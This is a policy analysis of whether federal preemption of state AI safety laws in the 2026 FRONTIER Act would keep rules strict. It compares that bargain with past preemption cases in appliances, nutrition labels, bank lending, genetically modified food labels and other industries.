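The best argument for preemption starts with the fact that a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can decide what the whole country gets, even though people elsewhere can't vote there. The dangers also cross state lines, and judging them may take classified information that states don't have. Only the federal government could realistically test every frontier model and order a company to stop using one. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its present $15 million. Finally, preemption is what sponsors can offer Republicans and companies in exchange for such powers, so those who insist on keeping every state law may end up with no federal rule.

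The objection that one state's AI rules affect people in other states who have no say in them is weaker than it sounds for the laws now in force. When California makes a developer publish its safety plan, people in Ohio can read it too, and they pay almost nothing for it. The objection would be strong against a state that banned the release of a model, but no state has done that.

The best argument against preemption is that Congress acts more slowly than the states. States wrote, amended and copied their frontier laws in under a year, while Congress has yet to pass one, and both federal bills borrow heavily from the state laws. If Congress imposed a permanent ceiling, states would have to wait for it to address any danger that nobody foresaw in 2026. Buzbee's worry about freezing regulation seems at least as serious for AI as for pollution. Enforcement would also depend more on one administration,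 although the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue under the federal standard.

ARI's complaint about the gap before auditors are ready is easier to address. Congress could keep each state rule in force until the matching federal one takes effect, as the 2016 chemicals law does for most existing state restrictions. For the deeper problem, Congress could let the ban on state rules expire while the federal duties continued, as in the 1996 credit-reporting law, so that companies would have to bargain again. The June draft would have let the ban and the main federal duties expire together, and the July bill sets no end date for the ban.

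## Comparing the cases: which coalitions kept a common rule strict

The AI bills of 2026 would end stricter state laws in return for federal duties. Other industries have sought similar bargains. Makers of home appliances and packaged food asked for one national rule and got a strict one, while national banks and the opponents of labels on genetically modified food got weak ones.

### Appliance efficiency, 1987

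In 1974 California created an energy commission that could set efficiency standards for appliances. Four years later Congress told the Energy Department to write national standards that would override the states'. The Reagan administration opposed such standards on principle, and in 1983 the department decided that they would not save a significant amount of energy. That decision still overrode state law, a result known as null preemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, and in 1985 a federal appeals court threw the decision out. Hodges (2021) explains that the ruling also ended the preemption.

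Manufacturers now faced a growing number of state standards and no federal one. California had tightened its limits for refrigerators and central air conditioners in 1984, and by 1986 Arizona, Florida, Kansas, Massachusetts and New York had adopted standards for one or more products. Nadel and Goldstein (1996), who both worked for groups that campaigned for the standards, report in *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards* that the manufacturers offered to negotiate with NRDC. The two sides reached a deal by the middle of 1986. President Reagan vetoed the first version of the bill that November but signed a nearly identical one in March 1987.

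The act itself set minimum efficiency levels for refrigerators, furnaces, water heaters and most other large appliances, and gave the department a schedule of reviews running to 2007. The department could tighten a standard but not loosen it. In return, states gave up nearly all their power over these products. A state that wanted its own standard had to show "unusual and compelling" local interests. Klass (2010) found that the department had never approved a request. Only California had tried, and the department turned down its petition on washing machines in 2006.

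The department enforces the standards, but anyone may sue a manufacturer that breaks them or sue the department for missing a deadline. Congress also provided that if the department did not update the refrigerator standard by January 1990, the stricter limits California had adopted in 1984 would apply in that state from 1993. The department finished six weeks before the deadline, and no manufacturer challenged the new standard in court.

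The average new refrigerator used 1,726 kilowatt-hours a year in 1972 and 653 in 1994. Higher electricity prices and utility rebates helped, but efficiency generally improved most around the time new standards took effect. Manufacturers and campaigners made the same bargain for other products. In 1992, for example, Congress set standards for lamps after Massachusetts had passed a lamp law.

### Nutrition labels, 1990

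In the late 1980s more than twenty state legislatures were considering nearly 70 food-labeling bills, according to Governing's *'Save us From the States!'*. Food manufacturers wanted one federal law instead. Consumer groups, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association also wanted a federal law, and Representative Henry Waxman and Senator Howard Metzenbaum, both Democrats, led the effort in Congress. President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed the House bill in *Statement of Administration Policy* (Bush 1990), calling it unnecessary because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already writing labeling rules, but Bush signed the final act that November.

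Manufacturers had said they would support the bill only if it made both labeling and food safety rules uniform, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Food Labeling* (1992). They got uniformity on labeling, but states kept their own food safety requirements.

The act required companies to list calories, fats, cholesterol, sodium, sugars, fiber and protein on most packaged food and banned health claims that the government had not approved. State rules on nutrition labels and claims lapsed only once the FDA had finished its own, which avoided the kind of gap that critics of the FRONTIER Act fear. A state could also ask to keep a different rule that met a need for information the federal rule did not.

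States could enforce the federal rule in court, but they had to notify the FDA and wait 30 days before suing. The wait was 90 days if the FDA acted within the first 30, for example by sending the company a warning letter. A state could not sue while the FDA was pursuing the case in court or after the FDA had settled it.

Writers disagree about how strict the law was. Fu and Phillips-Robins call its rules tough, while Governing treats it as the classic example of industry getting a weak standard, because companies had to list nutrients but not explain their effects on health. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Nutritional Information to Reduce Chronic Diseases* adds that Congress exempted nearly half of consumer food spending, including restaurant meals and fresh meat. But before the law, shoppers could not judge how healthy most packaged foods were, so it was much stricter than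 the state rules then in force, though narrower than some of the bills.

Industry kept bargaining after the law passed. In *Why Let Junk Wear a Cloak of Health?*, the consumer advocate Silverglade (1992) accused food processors of backing the law to get rid of tougher state labels and then trying to weaken the FDA's rules on claims. The new labels still appeared in 1994. Updates came slowly. Companies did not have to list trans fats until 2006, although scientists had known of their dangers since the 1970s. In 2010, after several states and cities had required calorie counts on menus, Congress extended the requirement to large restaurant chains nationwide, and many of the chains welcomed it.

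### State lending rules and national banks, 2004

National banks hold a federal charter and answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury. In 1999 North Carolina passed the first broad state law against predatory mortgages, which have high fees or payments that borrowers cannot afford. More than a dozen states followed. Georgia's law, which took effect in October 2002, was one of the strictest because it could make investors who bought high-cost loans liable for the original lender's violations.

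National City, a bank based in Ohio, asked the OCC to declare that Georgia's law did not apply to it. The OCC agreed in 2003, and in January 2004 it issued rules that exempted national banks nationwide from state laws on mortgage terms, disclosures and licensing. In place of those laws, it barred national banks from unfair or deceptive practices and from lending mainly on the value of a home without regard to whether the borrower could repay. A companion rule reserved nearly all enforcement against national banks to the OCC.

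State attorneys general and consumer groups objected, but the OCC did not need their agreement or a vote in Congress. The OCC also had a reason to please the banks, because their fees fund it and they can choose between state and federal charters. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both switched from New York charters to national ones in 2004.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Lisa Madigan, then Illinois's attorney general, told the official inquiry that the OCC had been "particularly zealous" in thwarting the states and lax in protecting consumers. The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism*, which quotes Madigan, goes further and says fraud spread because state enforcers were absent. That probably blames the OCC's rules for too much. They stopped states from policing national banks and their mortgage subsidiaries, but states could still police independent mortgage companies, which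 made many of the riskiest loans.

In 2009 the Supreme Court allowed state attorneys general to sue national banks again under state laws that federal law had not displaced. The following year the Dodd-Frank Act limited the OCC's power to override state consumer laws and made the new federal consumer protections a minimum that states could exceed.

### Labels for genetically modified food, 2016

Vermont's 2014 law required packaged food made with genetically modified ingredients to carry a label disclosing this in words from July 2016, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. The Grocery Manufacturers Association sued, but in 2015 a federal judge declined to suspend the law. The House then passed a bill that would have barred state labels and left labeling voluntary. A similar bill stalled in the Senate in March 2016 with 48 of the 60 votes it needed.

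Meanwhile, Vermont's deadline was changing what companies did. In January, Campbell had broken with most of the industry and endorsed a mandatory national label. Two days after the Senate vote, General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide, because labeling them only for Vermont would cost too much. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry worried less about one state having a different rule than about what Vermont's label said and how far it might spread. A week before Vermont's law took effect, the Republican chairman of the Senate agriculture committee and its senior Democrat agreed on a bill, and Congress passed it in July.

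The federal law makes companies disclose genetically modified ingredients, but they may do it with words, a symbol or a digital code that shoppers have to scan. Disclosure became compulsory only in January 2022. The Agriculture Department's rule exempted refined sugar and oil if tests could not detect modified genetic material, until a federal appeals court ruled against that exemption in October 2025. The department can audit a company and publish the findings, but it cannot fine the company or recall its food. States may enforce only rules identical to the federal one.

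The General Mills announcement suggests that the federal law left shoppers with weaker labeling than they would have had without it. At least some large companies were about to print Vermont's label on packages in all fifty states, so shoppers far from Vermont lost a clear label and got one they may have to scan.

### The cases side by side

The table sets these four cases beside the main episodes from vehicles, chemicals, privacy and AI. The last column compares each federal rule with the strictest state rule of the time, the population-weighted average of state rules, and what would probably have happened without a federal rule, in that order.

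| Case | Industry | States already acting | Floor or ceiling | State enforcement | Federal replacement | Outcome by the three yardsticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances, 1987 | Mostly united | 6 | Ceiling | Mostly lost | Levels set in the statute | About equal, stricter, probably stricter |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Mostly united | Bills in more than 20 | Ceiling on labels only | Kept | Detailed rule | Stricter, stricter, probably stricter |
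| Bank lending, 2004 | National banks united | More than 12 | Ceiling | Lost until 2009 | Two broad bans | Weaker, probably weaker, weaker |
| Genetically modified food, 2016 | Mostly united | 1, with 2 waiting | Ceiling | Identical rules only | Weak label | Weaker, stricter, probably weaker |
| Car smog limits, 1967 | United | 1 | Ceiling, except for California | Kept by California | Limits like California's | Equal, stricter, unclear |
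| Car greenhouse gases, 2009 | United | California, with more than 12 ready to follow | Single rule by agreement | California kept its power | Strict limits | About equal, stricter, stricter |
| Car greenhouse gases, 2026 | Tesla against the rest | California and its followers | Ceiling, disputed in court | Partly lost | Looser fuel economy rule | Weaker, weaker, weaker |
| Chemicals, 2016 | Mostly united | Many, on different chemicals | Ceiling, one chemical at a time | Identical rules only | Limits as the EPA finishes them | Mixed, stricter, stricter |
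| Credit reports, 2003 | United | 7 with free reports | Ceiling on some subjects | Kept | New consumer rights | Mixed, stricter, unclear |
| Spam, 2003 | Advertisers united | More than 30 | Ceiling, except on fraud | Kept | Right to opt out | Weaker, about equal, weaker |
| AI ban, 2025 (defeated) | Split | 41 with some AI law | Null preemption | Lost | None | Weaker, weaker, weaker |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 (not passed) | Split | 3 | Ceiling on frontier safety rules | Kept | Plans, audits, federal power to suspend models | Partly stricter, stricter, unclear |

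Industry unity explains little about which rules stayed strict, because companies were mostly united behind both the strict rules of 1987 and 1990 and the weak ones of 2003 and 2004. The number of states with their own laws also explains little. More than thirty states had spam laws when Congress passed a weak federal one, while the 1990 nutrition law was demanding even though few state bills had passed.

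That is compatible with the earlier arithmetic. Each new state law raises the strictest rule a company will accept, but the company will accept a rule that strict only if somebody can stop it from getting a weaker one. In 1986 manufacturers could not expect another empty federal standard, because NRDC had just beaten the Energy Department in court, but in 2004 nobody could stop the OCC.

### Firms that already comply

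Companies that have paid to meet a standard, or that sell the means of meeting it, often defend it. Carrier, which makes air conditioners, found in the 1970s that its efficient models sold poorly in places without standards, and it came to support standards in general. In 1995 General Electric and Maytag lobbied Congress for a freeze on new standards. Nadel and Goldstein think the two companies feared that a stricter washing-machine standard would help Whirlpool, which had announced machines that would meet it. Whirlpool and Carrier opposed the freeze.

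The episode is also evidence against the pattern. Maytag lobbied for the freeze even though it had announced similar machines, and Congress blocked new standards for the rest of the 1996 fiscal year despite Whirlpool's opposition. Tesla also failed in its defense of greenhouse-gas limits in 2026. In the fight over genetically modified food, organic producers sold the obvious alternative, yet their main trade association backed the 2016 compromise. The law let them advertise certified organic food as free of genetic modification, so they had less need of a clear warning on other products.

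Existing investment protected appliance standards better in 2025, when the Energy Department proposed weakening or removing them for 17 products. deLaski, in *Manufacturers Warn Trump's Proposed Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Would Strand Investments*, found more than thirty comments from manufacturers and their associations against the plan and none in favor. DeLaski runs a group that campaigns for the standards, but the manufacturers' reasons are convincing. The Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers said the washing-machine proposal would waste millions of dollars companies had already spent. Faucet makers expected a flood of cheap imports.

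The same companies do not want stricter standards. Two months after those objections made the news, Jennifer Cleary asked Congress, on behalf of the appliance manufacturers' association, to strengthen preemption and end the requirement that the department review each standard every six years (Cleary, 2025, *Testimony of Jennifer Cleary*). Cleary pointed out that the latest standard for microwave ovens would save a household about seven cents a month.

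In August 2026 the association and fourteen other industry groups generally supported a plan to make new standards harder to adopt but asked the department not to reopen standards that were already final, the trade publication Facilities Dive reported. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *Coalition of U.S. States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge*, expected that some companies might even defend rollbacks of recent standards if they had not yet spent most of the money needed to comply. Firms that already comply therefore tend to defend a rule as it stands, which keeps it strict only if something else made it strict first.

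The ban on loosening appliance standards strengthens this effect. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) argues that companies look harder for cheap ways to comply when they cannot lobby the Department of Energy for a lower standard.

### A large state that keeps its own power

California's power to set its own car standards helped to produce the strict national program of 2009, because carmakers could not be sure of one rule without the state's agreement. For appliances, federal standards went on tightening even after California lost almost all its power to set its own in 1987. The ban on loosening standards and the right to sue over missed deadlines helped keep the appliance rules strict, as California's power did for cars.

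Neither arrangement is entirely safe from Congress. In 2025 it cancelled several recent appliance standards by simple majority, the same method it used on California's waivers. Older appliance standards are harder to remove because the law bans loosening them, and repealing that ban would normally take 60 votes in the Senate.

If the Energy Department removed the standards anyway, states could set their own only for products that had lost every federal standard, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *States Can Avert Utility Bill Hikes from Federal Efficiency Standards Rollbacks* (2026). For example, an appliance might be limited to 100 units of energy under an old standard and 80 under a newer one. If the department cancels both, a state can restore the limit of 80. If it cancels only the newer one, the old limit of 100 still applies and states can't set a stricter one,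 so the milder rollback could leave appliances less efficient than the full one. New York, Vermont, Colorado and Hawaii have passed laws that would automatically bring back some federal standards where states are free to do so.

A state with strong powers can also stand in the way of a strict federal rule, as California did with the 2022 privacy bill.

### No override without a replacement

In several cases, legislators improved the result by refusing to remove state laws without getting something in return. The Senate's rejection of voluntary labels in March 2016 forced food companies to accept mandatory disclosure, and AI companies offered to accept federal duties after the Senate voted against a ban on state AI laws in 2025. But Congress also insisted on a replacement for state appliance standards in 1978, and the Energy Department set almost no standards until a court intervened. The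 replacement in the 2016 food law was also weak.

Who set the details explains part of the difference. In 1987 Congress wrote the efficiency levels into the statute, and in 1990 it listed the nutrients that labels must show. The 2016 food law left much more to the Agriculture Department, which then exempted many products. Chemicals are a partial exception. Congress left every limit to the EPA, which did write some strict ones, though it took eight years to finish the first of them under the new process.

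Food companies are now testing how firmly Congress will keep to this principle. In 2006 the House passed a bill that would have extended federal preemption to state food safety warnings, which the 1990 law had exempted. The Vindicator's *Federal bill threatens states' food-safety laws* reported that 37 state attorneys general opposed it, and the Senate never voted on it. The dispute returned when California banned four food additives in 2023, West Virginia banned several dyes, and legislators in more than thirty states introduced bills on additives in 2025. NAM (2026), a policy paper from the National Association of Manufacturers, argues that companies do not make food state by state, so separate labels make them manage several versions of one product. It says this hurts small and mid-sized companies most, as one would expect of a fixed cost.

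The draft FRESH Act, which Representative Kat Cammack released in April 2026, would override state rules on additives, contaminants and warning labels. Lynn and Broad Leib (2026), in *The Proposed Federal “FRESH” Act and the Impact of Its Preemption Provision*, point out that the draft would override state rules even where no federal rule exists. They think it could also end state rules for restaurants and limits on heavy metals in spices. Their claim about restaurants may be too broad, because the clause covers food in interstate commerce and a court might find that it doesn't apply to local kitchens. For contaminants without a federal limit, though, the draft comes close to null preemption.

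### State officials as enforcers

The nutrition law kept state attorneys general as enforcers and the bank rules shut them out, which seems to explain some of the difference in results. State food officials told the Institute of Medicine's committee that attorneys general had taken up food labeling only because the FDA had neglected it. If the FDA neglected it again, the states could step in, although consumer groups warned in the National Academies' *Issues Raised by States, Consumers, and Industry* that the notice period would discourage some of them. When the OCC was lenient with national banks, state attorneys general could not step in to protect borrowers.

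The spam law was weak even though state attorneys general could sue under it, because they could enforce only what Congress had required. Appliance standards worked well with little state enforcement, because a laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses and manufacturers have good reason to report a rival's false figure. Regulators in Washington have a much harder time seeing whether a lender misled a borrower. State enforcement therefore probably matters most for rules about conduct, which include privacy rules and much of AI regulation.

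Companies object that fifty state enforcers can interpret the same rule differently. The Regulatory Review answers that states often coordinate. State bank supervisors, for example, share data and run joint examinations.

### Deadlines that reopen the bargain

Consumers won free credit reports in 2003 because the industry's protection from state laws was about to run out. The refrigerator clause of 1987 worked in a similar way, since California's stricter limits would apply if the Energy Department missed its deadline. Most of the department's other deadlines carried no such penalty, and by 1996 all its reviews under the 1987 act were behind schedule, some by up to five years. States and environmental groups had to sue in 2005 to get a binding timetable.

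An expiry date favors whichever side loses less if nothing passes, so it does not always favor stricter rules. In 2003 banks and credit bureaus would have lost their ceiling, so they made concessions. The EPA's power to collect fees for reviewing chemicals was due to end in September 2026, and Congress extended it only to December 11, which gives those who want a looser chemicals law something to bargain with. The AI draft of June 2026 had a shared expiry date, which would have given both sides something to lose.

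Congress can also set a deadline for the states. In 1999 it threatened to create a national licensing body for insurance agents unless a majority of states adopted uniform or reciprocal licensing rules within three years. Enough states acted in time, although Governor Mike Leavitt of Utah had predicted in Governing that they would fail. The industry got much of the consistency it wanted without a federal ceiling.

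### How far the comparison reaches

Twelve cases are too few to support a statistic, and some were chosen for their contrasting results, so the share that ended with strict rules is not meaningful. A fairer sample would include every attempt to override state law, even those that failed. According to Governing, the Congressional Budget Office counted 35 such bills in 1999 alone. Bills that failed with little notice may have had different coalitions behind them than bills that became law or were famously defeated.

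The appliance and nutrition laws both had determined advocates, states that were already acting and a Congress in which the parties still cooperated fairly often, so nobody can tell from these two cases which condition mattered most. The chemicals law of 2016 passed with large bipartisan majorities in a more divided period, which suggests that timing alone does not decide the outcome. Whether a law stayed strict is also a matter of judgment, as the disagreement over the nutrition law shows. The cases are not independent either, because the same trade associations and campaign groups learned from one bargain and reused its terms in the next.

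All twelve cases come from the United States, where one election can put new people in charge of an agency and a minority of senators can block most laws. In the European Union, national governments vote on the common rule and their own regulators usually enforce it. The states' consent and their role as enforcers, two of the conditions that vary most among the American cases, are therefore partly built into every European case, so European history offers little evidence of what happens when they are missing.
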